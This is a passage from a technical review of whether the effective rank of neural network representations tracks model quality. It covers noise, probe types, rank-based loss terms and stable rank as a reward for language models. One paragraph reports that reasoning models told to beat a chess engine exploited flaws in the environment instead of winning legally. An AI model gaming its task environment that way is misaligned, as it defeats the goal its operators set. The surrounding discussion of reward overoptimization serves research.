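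A simple example shows how the extremal mechanism could work. A representation has ten signal directions, each with a singular value of 1, and we add 90 directions of pure noise, each with a singular value of a.

| a | Effective rank | Effective rank on squared values | Noise share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57 | 16 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 89 | 53 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

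The signal is the same in every row. Adding noise until it makes up 8% of the variance produces more than half of the possible increase in effective rank. The last 11 points, from 89 to 100, require doubling the noise share from 45% to 90%. Stopping early may therefore do little damage, but maximizing effective rank produces a representation that is mostly noise. Squaring the singular values lowers the middle figures but leaves the maximum in the same place.

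How much the noise matters depends on how people use the representation. A nearest-neighbor probe relies on distances, and every direction contributes to them in proportion to its variance. If signal and noise are both normal, then at a = 0.1 a photograph is practically always closer to a match with exactly the same signal than to an unrelated photograph. At a = 1 the match is closer only about 72% of the time, and it would seldom be the nearest in a collection with hundreds of unrelated photographs.

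An unregularized linear probe can undo any rescaling, so it does equally well at a = 0.1 and a = 1. In both cases, 90 of its inputs are useless but get some weight by chance. With 1,000 labeled examples, these inputs raise the probe's expected excess error from about 1% to 11% of the variance that no probe could predict. With a million examples, the increase would be negligible.

A ridge probe comes between the two. With a penalty of 0.1, it keeps 91% of the unregularized probe's coefficient along each signal direction. Along the noise directions it keeps 9% at a = 0.1 but 91% at a = 1, so it removes most of the noise only when the noise is weak.

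A tenfold increase in rank could thus look harmless in a linear evaluation with plenty of labels but ruin a search engine built on the same representation. A test for decoupling that uses only one kind of probe could miss the damage.

### A turning point without any noise

Even when every direction carries information, raising the rank can help a probe at first and hurt it later. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, derive when this happens for a ridge probe with a fixed penalty μ. If the representation has variance λᵢ along direction i, and the target depends on that direction with coefficient θᵢ, the error caused by the penalty is

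μ² Σ θᵢ² / (λᵢ + μ)²

As in the earlier ridge example, a more even spectrum helps if the target depends on the weak directions and hurts if it depends on the strong ones. A target that depends on both can have a turning point. Take two directions with a total variance of 2, set μ = 1, and let the stronger direction account for 80% of the sum of the squared coefficients. With the effective rank computed from the variances, the results are:

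| Variances | Effective rank | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.80 and 0.20 | 1.38 | 0.241 |
| 1.45 and 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.217 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 0.250 |

The rank rises throughout, but the error first falls and then rises above its starting value. No step removes information, so the error of a probe with a negligible penalty would have no turning point.

There is still a limited case for an even spectrum. Santoso and colleagues prove that equal variances minimize the error for the worst possible target. Maximum rank is therefore a reasonable aim when the future task is unknown, though it is rarely the best choice for a particular task.

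### Interventions and gaming

The causal mechanism applies when someone changes the system instead of choosing among finished ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several versions, including an intervention on a shared cause, such as a learning rate that affects both rank and accuracy. Once an engineer uses the best learning rate for every run, the remaining differences in rank have other causes and may be unrelated to accuracy.

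A measure can also be manipulated directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. A study by Santoso and colleagues is close to an example. They trained text encoders to represent misspelled text so that another system could recover the correct text. One encoder learned only to give corrupted and clean text similar representations, while the other also learned to predict the clean text. Both had a loss term that pushes representations to spread out evenly.

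The two encoders had nearly identical ranks, measured on representations averaged over each text. But when Santoso and colleagues trained speech synthesizers on the frozen representations, the word error rate on corrupted text was 99% for the first encoder and 22% for the second. The training recipes differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap. Still, rank failed to distinguish a nearly useless representation from a much better one when both encoders were trained with a loss term acting on the spectrum.

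Adversarial failures require someone whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. Such a person could easily game effective rank by whitening, a linear transformation that gives every direction equal variance. Whitening raises the effective rank of any centered, full-rank representation to its maximum. If a public repository sorted models by effective rank, developers could whiten their models' outputs to reach the top without adding any information.

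An image network in ordinary training isn't an agent of this kind. Gradient descent may find an unwanted way to raise the rank, but the extremal and causal mechanisms already cover that. Language models are a less clear case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022, excluded adversarial effects because its models weren't capable enough for such strategies. This assumption is out of date. Maier and colleagues point to experiments in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to win against a chess engine. When the models judged that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment.

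### The template from reward models

The best-known demonstration of decoupling comes from reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the goal. It trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgments to serve as proxies, then gradually optimized a language model's answers for the proxy score, measuring the gold score along the way.

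The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they selected the best of n answers by proxy score, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. The peak is at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

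Selecting among a handful of candidates is mild optimization, as measured by KL divergence. Choosing the best of n gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.0 for n = 20 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Someone choosing among 20 models by rank may therefore never select strongly enough to reach a turning point.

The regressional mechanism in its simplest form cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because independent normal noise would have slowed the improvement without reversing it. The OpenAI researchers attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, because optimization produced answers unlike those the proxies had learned from. The same reasoning would apply if accuracy fell under stronger optimization for effective rank.

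Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt to select from. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could achieve. That score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is how the gain from picking the best of a set of normal draws grows with the size of the set. The fit had an R² of 0.992, but for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm did almost as well (0.990).

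More data thus made reward models safer to optimize, though with sharply diminishing returns. Effective rank cannot be improved this way because it is a fixed formula. Measuring it on more inputs makes the number more precise but does not make it track model accuracy more closely.

A turning point isn't inevitable either. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized imperfect rewards in small artificial environments where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives one reason an imperfect proxy can be harmless. A proxy that equals the goal plus a constant still ranks the candidates correctly, even though every value is wrong.

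### A stepwise test for decoupling

To apply this template to effective rank, a researcher would add a rank term to the training loss and increase its weight in steps from zero. Keeping the data, architecture, number of updates and other settings fixed would avoid the confounding in ordinary sweeps. At each step, the researcher would measure the rank and held-out performance using several random seeds. The steps should continue until increasing the weight no longer changes the rank, even if performance has already dipped, because it could recover. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, the goal rises, falls and then rises again.

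If performance stays flat from the start while the rank climbs, the rank was probably never a cause of quality in that setting. If performance first improves and then stalls or falls, the rank has stopped tracking it, and the turning point shows how much optimization pressure is safe. Karwowski and colleagues measure the fall as the difference between the final performance and the best performance along the way. This comparison needs several seeds, because taking the best of many noisy measurements will produce an apparent fall even when none exists.

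A heavier rank term also reduces the influence of the original loss, so performance could fall simply because the network learns its main task less well. A control run with an equally strong term that doesn't target rank would help separate the two explanations. The best learning rate may also change with the weight of the term. Keeping the learning rate fixed makes the comparison clean but could make a heavy rank term look worse than it would with a tuned rate.

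Two 2026 studies come close to such a test. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter language model with LoRA, a method that trains only small matrices added to the existing weights. Raising the maximum rank of these additions from 1 to 64 raised their effective rank from 1.0 to 13.8. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems stayed about the same up to a maximum rank of 32 and then declined. The runs with maximum ranks of 128 and 256 collapsed, with effective ranks of 9.7 and 18.0, so no single effective-rank cutoff separated working models from failed ones. But the sweep used one seed, measured the rank of weight updates instead of representations, and added trainable parameters with each increase in maximum rank.

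Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-JEPA*, studied models that predict the consequences of actions and use these predictions to plan. The standard version has a loss term that pushes its 192-dimensional representations toward equal variance in every direction. Zhao and colleagues relaxed this by applying the term separately within smaller random subspaces. The effective rank fell in all four test environments and planning improved:

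| Environment | Success with the full constraint | Success with the relaxed constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 84.3% | 95.0% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| OGB-Cube (3D manipulation) | 67.3% | 76.3% |

With six seeds per version, the gains on Two-Room and OGB-Cube are too large to plausibly be chance, but the other two could be noise. Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of subspaces from 1 to 64. On Two-Room, success rose from 87% with one subspace to 95% with 32, then fell slightly with 64. Using fewer subspaces increases the pressure toward an even spectrum, so these results fit the pattern the test looks for, in which a little more pressure helps and much more hurts. However, their results for this sweep don't include ranks, so they don't show at what rank the improvement stopped.

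## Adding rank terms to the training loss

The stepwise test for decoupling requires a loss term that changes the rank directly. Researchers have added such terms when training image models, text encoders and game-playing agents. Some of these terms improved performance by raising the rank and others by lowering it. In one case, a term that raised the rank and a term that lowered it used the same formula with opposite signs.

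### What an entropy term does to each direction

The most direct choice is the entropy H from the definition of effective rank. Subtracting αH from the loss makes training raise the rank if α is positive and lower it if α is negative. If S is the sum of the singular values and pₖ is the share of σₖ, then

∂H/∂σₖ = −(log pₖ + H) / S

This slope is positive when pₖ is below exp(−H), which is one divided by the effective rank. Raising the entropy therefore strengthens every direction whose share is below that cutoff and weakens every one above it. For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3.36 and the cutoff is 0.297.

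| Singular value | Share | Slope of the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | −0.065 |
| 2 | 0.250 | +0.022 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.108 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.108 |

Even the second-strongest direction gets a push upward, and each of the two weakest gets a push five times as strong.

The formula doesn't depend on what a direction encodes. In the earlier example, ten signal directions have singular values of 1 and 90 noise directions have singular values of 0.1. Each signal direction has a share of 0.053, which is above the cutoff of about 0.018, and each noise direction has a share of 0.005, which is below it, so the entropy term shrinks the signal and amplifies the noise.

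The main loss may do little to stop this. If the next layer gives a noise direction a weight of zero, the noise can grow without making the network's output any worse. Self-supervised training discourages noise that differs between two versions of a photograph, but it doesn't discourage the memorized codes described earlier.

Squaring the singular values changes which directions have the largest gradient. Suppose the example had a fifth direction with a singular value of 0.01. The slope along it would be about 0.68 for the ordinary entropy and about 0.01 for the squared version. The squared version can therefore even out active directions, but it does little to restore one that has nearly vanished.

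### Variance, covariance and a Gaussian target

VICReg raises the rank without computing singular values. Its variance term penalizes a unit only when its standard deviation over a batch is below 1. Two identical units could satisfy this term, so VICReg also has a covariance term, which sums the squared covariances between different units and divides by the number of units.

If every unit has a variance of exactly 1, the covariance term is a disguised rank measure. With D units and a covariance term of c, the definition of the participation ratio gives

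participation ratio = D / (1 + c)

With 256 units, lowering c from 1 to 0 raises the participation ratio from 128 to 256. But neither term requires equal variances, so two uncorrelated units with standard deviations of 3 and 1 incur no penalty, although their effective rank is only 1.75.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) sets a stricter target with its loss term, SIGReg, which pushes a model's outputs toward an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. At each training step, SIGReg projects the batch onto newly chosen random directions and measures how far the projected values in each direction are from a standard normal distribution. If the projections matched that distribution in every possible direction, the outputs would have exactly the target distribution. Checking only the mean and standard deviation of each projection would turn the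 method into VICReg as the number of directions grows.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that this distribution is the best one when the future task is unknown. They show that, for a fixed total variance, equal variances make the weights of an unregularized linear probe least noisy. In the four-direction example, equalizing the variances would cut the total variance of the probe's weights by about two thirds. But this doesn't improve the predictions, since an unregularized probe can undo any rescaling.

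Another result, for ridge probes, is a worst-case guarantee like the one Santoso and colleagues proved. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that the structure of natural tasks can favor uneven variances. Balestriero and LeCun also have results for nearest-neighbor and kernel methods, where scaling does affect predictions, so their case doesn't depend only on linear probes.

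### A sweep with a turning point

LeJEPA's loss gives SIGReg a weight of λ and the matching term a weight of 1 − λ. Balestriero and LeCun trained 50-layer networks with different values of λ for 400 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows linear-probe accuracy, in percent, for models trained with four or eight altered versions of each photograph.

| λ | Four versions | Eight versions |
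|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| 0.01 | 84.4 | 83.6 |
| 0.02 | 84.7 | 83.5 |
| 0.05 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| 0.2 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | not reported | 77.7 |

Balestriero and LeCun describe performance as stable and recommend a λ of 0.05. Performance is fairly stable near the peak, but with eight versions the highest weight eliminates most of the gain.

This sweep went far enough to find a turning point, but it does not show that excessive rank caused the decline. The results don't include the rank at each λ. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 also makes SIGReg 19 times as strong relative to the matching term, which could explain the decline by itself. The best λ was higher with eight versions than with four, which suggests that the balance between the two terms matters.

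The combined training loss remained a useful guide to model quality even though the models were trained to reduce it. Across many settings, its Spearman correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of about 0.85, which rose to nearly 0.99 when the loss was divided by roughly λ^0.4. The loss includes the matching term as well as SIGReg, so a model could not achieve a low loss just by spreading its outputs.

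### Did SIGReg make the outputs isotropic?

Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg often fails to produce the isotropic Gaussian distribution it targets. They generated batches of 256 outputs with 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a lower-dimensional subspace, and adjusted the outputs to minimize SIGReg. SIGReg's test then accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions, and 90% of those confined to 32, as samples from the isotropic Gaussian.

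The reason is sampling noise. For normally distributed outputs with the right total variance, Das and Chaudhari show that the expected value of SIGReg depends approximately on the batch size and the participation ratio alone. If the participation ratio is 48 out of 64, the projections' variance differs across directions, with a spread (itself measured as a variance) of about 0.010. With 256 samples, chance alone makes the estimate of each projection's variance fluctuate around its true value with a variance of about 0.008. Larger batches reduce this noise, but more random directions don't help. With 1,024 samples, SIGReg correctly rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

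The same weakness appeared in actual training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the participation ratio of a SIGReg model's 64-dimensional outputs was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. These figures come from 10,000 images, so the small-sample bias described earlier can't explain much of the shortfall from 64.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that the Gaussian target conflicts with the matching term. In an isotropic Gaussian, a point's distance from the origin is independent of its direction. Training can reduce the matching penalty by placing ambiguous photographs, whose altered versions have the most dissimilar representations, closer to the origin. Since ambiguous photographs tend to lie between classes, distance and direction become related.

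One alternative to SIGReg uses separate terms for the distances, the angles between outputs, and the independence of distance and direction. After 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, averaged over three seeds, SIGReg reached 78.9%, while the alternative reached 80.0% with all three terms and 81.0% without the independence term.

Even without the independence term, the target has nearly equal variances in all directions, so this result is not evidence for a low rank, despite the paper's title. Das and Chaudhari prove a bound on these variances which, for 64 dimensions, implies a participation ratio of at least 60. On Tiny-ImageNet, the model without the independence term had a participation ratio of 49 to 53, compared with 40 for SIGReg. A higher rank accompanied better accuracy, although rank and accuracy were measured on different datasets and the new terms changed more than the rank.

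### Collapse with and without a regularizer

In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (August 2026), Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki compared several such terms in the same small network. They trained it on unlabeled photographs for 200 epochs with five seeds. The main loss combined a SimCLR-style contrastive term with a term for predicting hidden parts of each photograph. They computed the squared version of effective rank from the projector's 256-dimensional outputs, and trained the linear probe on the backbone.

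| Added term | Effective rank | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167.7 | 51.6 |
| SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0 |
| RDMReg, which has a sparser target than SIGReg | 109.8 | 55.1 |
| VICReg's variance and covariance terms | 248.4 | 51.1 |

The two terms that improved accuracy lowered the rank. VICReg's terms brought the rank close to its maximum of 256, but accuracy was slightly worse than with no added term. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the covariance term works against the prediction task because that task induces correlations between units. Each row of the table uses a single weight, so we can't use it to locate a turning point for any of the terms.

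SIGReg lowered the rank, which is surprising given its target. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained with SIGReg as the only loss, the effective rank was only 7.3, so their version may have been too weak to raise the rank. SIGReg was still useful here, but not because of a higher rank at the projector.

They also replaced the contrastive term with one that only pulls matching photographs together, which does nothing to prevent complete collapse. Adding SIGReg raised accuracy from 38.7% to 49.2%, with an effective rank of only 9.4. The paper reports a rank of 164.5 without SIGReg, but its text and spectrum plot show a collapse to a few directions, so that number is probably a mistake.

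In this setting, a higher weight on SIGReg raised the rank and lowered accuracy. The stepwise test is meant to detect this pattern, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't give the figures or report a control run with another equally strong term.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning and on weights

Kumar and colleagues needed a smooth substitute for the threshold rank in their value networks, so they used a penalty that lowers the largest singular value of each batch's features and raises the smallest. In the four-direction example, it would lower the 4, raise one of the 1s and leave the 2 alone.

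With a weight of 0.001, the penalty improved performance in many offline and online settings. Kumar and colleagues say that it addresses a symptom, not the root cause. Results at a single weight can't show whether a stronger penalty would start to hurt performance. It is also unclear whether the higher rank caused the improvement, because shrinking the largest singular value also limits the size of the features and probably of the predicted rewards, whose runaway growth accompanies failure in some value networks. Penalizing only the largest singular value would help to separate this effect from that of a higher rank. Gulcehre and colleagues found that a contrastive loss raised rank without raising scores, which is another reason to doubt that the higher rank caused the improvement.

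In *WERank*, Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues (2024) regularize the weights instead of the activations, noting that a penalty on the final outputs can leave earlier layers collapsed. For each weight matrix W, they penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which pushes the singular values of W toward 1. A layer with such weights largely preserves the spectrum of its input, apart from the effect of its nonlinear units.

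In a two-layer linear network trained on artificial data, VICReg alone left some directions of the weights weak, and adding the penalty prevented this. The penalty became less effective as the differences between altered versions of the same input grew.

On real data, Saheb Pasand and colleagues added the penalty to BGRL, a self-supervised method for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers and their citations. BGRL has no explicit protection against dimensional collapse. The penalty increased the rank but barely changed the accuracy:

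| Dataset | BGRL | With the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89.41 ± 1.24 | 89.54 ± 1.29 |
| CiteSeer | 81.47 ± 1.24 | 82.44 ± 1.45 |
| PubMed | 87.12 ± 0.45 | 87.51 ± 0.52 |
| DBLP | 85.57 ± 0.53 | 85.73 ± 0.51 |

All four gains are smaller than one standard deviation, but they have the same sign, so there may be a small real benefit. However, weights with similar singular values also help learning signals pass through a network, which could improve accuracy regardless of how the rank of the representations changes.

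### One term with both signs

A stronger design is to raise the rank in one set of runs and lower it in another. Both versions should improve performance if any extra loss term would help, but they should have opposite effects if the spectrum matters.

*VNE* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023) adds von Neumann entropy to the training loss with a positive or negative weight. They scaled each representation to length 1 and computed the entropy from the eigenvalues of the resulting uncentered matrix. One of their tasks was domain generalization, in which a model trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classifies a kind it has never seen. The table gives average accuracies in percent for a 50-layer network.

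| Dataset | Entropy raised | No entropy term | Entropy lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.3 | 85.2 | 86.9 |
| VLCS | 76.8 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| OfficeHome | 64.4 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.3 | 45.4 | 50.6 |

Lowering the entropy helped on all four datasets, and raising it hurt on three. With SWAD, a stronger training method, lowering it still helped, but by only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

The effects were the opposite in meta-learning, where a model learns new classes from one or five examples each. Raising the entropy improved accuracy for all six methods that Kim and colleagues tested, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. Lowering it reduced accuracy in every reported comparison, usually by one or two points. For one method, however, accuracy with one example per class fell from 48.0% to 29.5%.

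Kim and colleagues explain the reversal by what each task requires. In domain generalization, the classes stay the same while the style of the images changes, so a model benefits from discarding features tied to a particular style. When a task introduces new classes, they may depend on features that the old ones didn't need. Kim and colleagues warn that lowering the entropy too much could also discard features that hold across styles.

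This is good evidence that the spectrum, or something closely tied to it, influences performance, because a general benefit from regularization would not explain why the best sign depends on the task. But each comparison has only three points, so they show which direction of change helps but not how large the change should be.

The formula also matters, because a term that targets full rank can still remove most of the available directions. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues trained an 18-layer classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between the same matrix and a multiple of the identity. The penalty was meant to even out the spectrum, but on CIFAR-10 it left 447 of the layer's 512 units dead, compared with at most two with the entropy term.

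### Lowering the rank of sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. SimCSE, a contrastive method, produces embeddings by fine-tuning the language model BERT. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* that the threshold rank rose sharply early in fine-tuning and then declined. Its correlation with performance was 0.85 before the peak and −0.81 after it.

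They tested whether the second correlation was causal by adding an entropy term to the loss only after the peak. They measured performance as the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and people's, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten seeds. Performance was 80.9 without the term, 75.7 when the term raised the rank and 84.0 when the term lowered the rank. Changing the rank before the peak made little difference. The paper's formula has the wrong sign for lowering the rank, but the measured ranks did fall.

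Jung and colleagues then used rank reduction throughout the fine-tuning of five methods:

| Method | Rank before and after | Performance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 324 → 195 | 76.25 → 78.03 |
| MixCSE | 246 → 197 | 77.61 → 77.90 |
| ESimCSE | 246 → 230 | 78.26 → 78.41 |
| InfoCSE | 202 → 190 | 78.85 → 78.94 |
| PromptBERT | 219 → 198 | 78.86 → 78.93 |

All five methods improved with rank reduction, but only SimCSE gained more than 0.3 points, and its learning rate was also cut to a third of the original. In PromptBERT, rank reduction replaced one of the method's components. When Jung and colleagues kept that component and added rank reduction, PromptBERT scored 78.84, slightly below its original score.

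In the paper's control experiment, a term that only pulled the two versions of each sentence closer together also improved SimCSE, though by about one point less. Part of the gain may therefore come from matching the two versions better, which also happened later in ordinary fine-tuning as the rank fell.

Jung and colleagues searched for the best weight over a main range of 0.001 to 0.5 and chose 0.001, the lowest value, for SimCSE, MixCSE and ESimCSE. This suggests that stronger rank reduction worked less well, so lowering the rank, too, may help only up to a point. They don't report performance at the other weights, so it is unclear how quickly the benefit disappears as the weight increases.

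### A floor or a maximum?

Many people who use these terms would say that their goal is to prevent collapse, not to maximize rank, and that the term has served its purpose once a representation has enough directions. Giakoumoglou and colleagues take this view when they call effective rank a diagnostic for collapse rather than a quality score. On this view, a drop in accuracy when the term's weight is high is a reason to lower the weight, not to remove the term.

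If rank only has to reach some minimum, raising it should help most where training would otherwise come closest to collapse. The August 2026 study offers some support for this. A contrastive loss protects less against collapse when the batch is small, and SIGReg added 8.6 points of accuracy with batches of 128 photographs, compared with 3.4 points with batches of 512. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the entropy in seven image generators, which can fail by producing too little variety. The oldest and weakest generator improved the most and the strongest hardly changed, although the strongest also had the least room to improve.

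The meta-learning results fit the idea of a floor less well. Models trained without an entropy term already used 94% of their directions, yet raising the entropy still helped. In domain generalization, models trained without the term used only 3% of their directions, and lowering the entropy improved them. A floor could still exist in both cases, but it would have to be very high for meta-learning and very low for domain generalization.

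The loss terms themselves are also poor matches for the floor argument. A true floor would switch off above some chosen rank R₀, for example with the penalty

α · max(0, log R₀ − H)

With R₀ = 3, this penalty would not affect the four-direction example, because its effective rank is already 3.36. VICReg's variance term also has a threshold, applied to each unit, but its covariance term penalizes correlations until none remain, which is how the rank could reach 248 out of 256. SIGReg's target also has full rank, and Balestriero and LeCun defend it as the optimum, not as a safeguard.

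Using a floor still requires choosing R₀, and the right value depends on the task. A value well below the maximum may often be safe. But in the VICReg runs where stronger weight decay nearly halved the rank, accuracy barely changed on scenes and fell noticeably on car models. A floor that is high enough for one use of a backbone can therefore be too low for another.

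## Rank as a reward in reinforcement learning of language models

Researchers can train for a higher rank with rewards as well as loss terms. Some reward a language model's answers using only a geometric score, while others add that score to a reward for correct answers.

### From hidden states to an update

Most of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

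Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A KL divergence penalty often keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

In ordinary RLVR, the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A geometric reward requires no answer key. To compute it, one runs the answer through a language model, collects the hidden states of one layer in a matrix with one row per token, and calculates a number from the matrix's singular values, such as the stable rank. If four answers have stable ranks of 2, 3, 5 and 2, GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.82, 0, 1.63 and −0.82, and so reinforces the third answer whether or not it is correct.

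### Stable rank as the only reward

Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, use stable rank as a reward. They chose it after testing several measures on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers, each with one answer labeled as better. For each pair, they predicted that the answer with the higher score was the better one. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, using the last layer of Qwen3-8B.

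| Category | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Hard chat | 59.5 | 84.0 |
| Safety | 36.4 | 76.2 |
| Code | 76.1 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics | 12.8 | 84.3 |
| Overall | 54.5 | 84.0 |

Stable rank did about as well as asking the same model to grade each answer from 1 to 5 (83.7%). With four other models, its accuracy was 67% to 76%. On the safety pairs, it was right only 44% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, so as a reward it would have favored the worse answer more often than not.

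Effective rank looks useless overall, but its result on mathematics is far below chance, so it did carry information about these answers. Choosing the answer with the *lower* effective rank would have been right about 87% of the time, barring ties, which is better than stable rank. In chat, the better answers tended to have higher effective rank.

Answer length could explain the reversal. A longer answer adds rows to the matrix and usually some weak directions, which raise effective rank. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) notes that stable rank is comparatively insensitive to such weak directions. If the better answers are mostly longer in chat and shorter in mathematics, that would account for the reversal in effective rank. In that case, stable rank can't simply favor short answers, because it did well in both categories.

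The accuracy of stable rank depends heavily on the layer used to compute it. Tang and Yang found that it was close to chance in the early and middle layers and rose to between 70% and 85% on most categories in the final ones. They also report 95% to 98% on mathematics from layer 27 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but their main results give 66% for its final layer. Either one of these figures is wrong or the final layer isn't always the best.

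The paper describes stable rank as a ratio of variances, but its formula does not subtract the mean. If two answers both had the spectrum of the four-direction example, but with offsets of 20 and 40, their stable ranks would be 1.06 and 1.01 without centering, instead of 1.38. The score may therefore largely reflect how strongly an answer's tokens share one direction.

### Choosing among 16 answers

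Tang and Yang also used stable rank to pick the best of N answers to science and mathematics questions. They report an average gain of 11.3 percentage points over greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. But their tables imply a gain of about 5 points at N = 16, from roughly 37% to 42% averaged over four models. The relative gains average 14%, which doesn't match the reported figure either.

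Picking one of the 16 answers at random gave about 37% accuracy, so stable rank helped. But the individual results are noisy. The expected accuracy of a random pick doesn't depend on N, yet the measured accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AMC23, a small set of competition problems, was 27.5% at N = 4, 25% at N = 8 and 40% at N = 16.

### What the reward did in training

For the reinforcement learning experiments, Tang and Yang sampled eight answers per prompt from a general collection of prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps and a small DeepSeek-R1 model for 300. The first model's results, in percent, were:

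| Test | Before training | Trained with a reward model | Trained with stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 19.0 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| MMLU-redux (general knowledge) | 47.7 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| MATH500 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 52.4 |
| AIME25 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| AMC23 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |

The abstract reports these results as improvements of 10% on science and 19% on mathematics. Those figures match the relative advantage over the model trained with a reward model, which scored below the original model on both averages. Compared with the original model, the average for science and general knowledge rose by 1.2 points and the average for mathematics by 4.4. More than half of the rise in mathematics comes from AIME25, where 10 points correspond to three problems out of 30.

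With GPT-4o mini as the judge, training with stable rank also raised the model's rating for open-ended conversation from 1036 to 1062, while the other methods reached at most 1043. This is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond mathematics.

With stable rank as the reward, the DeepSeek model improved from 58.5% to 64.7% in mathematics, mostly through a rise from 43.6% to 58.5% on OlympiadBench. Every other reward that Tang and Yang tried, including the probability the model gave its own text, also brought OlympiadBench to at least 55%, so most of that gain can't be specific to stable rank. A run with random rewards would help show how much comes from this kind of training in general, but they don't report one. They also give only one result per method, with no variation between seeds.

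### Length, headings and connecting words

To find out what stable rank responds to, Tang and Yang correlated it with features of the 5,970 RewardBench answers. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

| Feature of the answer | Correlation with stable rank |
|---|---|
| Number of sentences | −0.37 |
| Uneven similarity between neighboring sentences | −0.36 |
| Consistent relevance to the prompt | 0.32 |
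| Number of tokens | −0.29 |
| Use of headings | −0.28 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.24 |

They interpret this as a preference for coherent, dense text and as protection against the known tendency of reward models to favor long answers. Stable rank does penalize some bad text. In one of their examples, an answer that kept repeating the same word had a low stable rank.

But a preference for short answers is also a bias, and a policy could exploit it by leaving out necessary steps. The correlations are not independent either, since longer texts repeat more words, so a smaller share of their words are distinct. The analysis doesn't hold length fixed or include a comparison with a rule that always picks the shorter answer.

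The use of words such as "because" had a Pearson correlation of 0.14 with stable rank but a Spearman correlation of almost zero. Tang and Yang think a few well-placed uses help but additional ones do not. A few unusual pairs could also produce this pattern.

When Tang and Yang kept only the first 128 tokens of prompt and answer, accuracy on code fell from 88% to 25%. They say that truncation removed essential program logic, but this alone should lower accuracy only to about 50%, the level of chance. Perhaps many pairs became identical after truncation and the resulting ties counted as errors. Accuracy changed little with limits of 512 tokens or more, or with different prompt formats.

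None of this shows what happens when a policy optimizes stable rank for a long time. Tang and Yang evaluate one endpoint per run and don't report how stable rank or answer length changed during training. The runs may have ended well before any turning point.

### Adding rank to a checked answer

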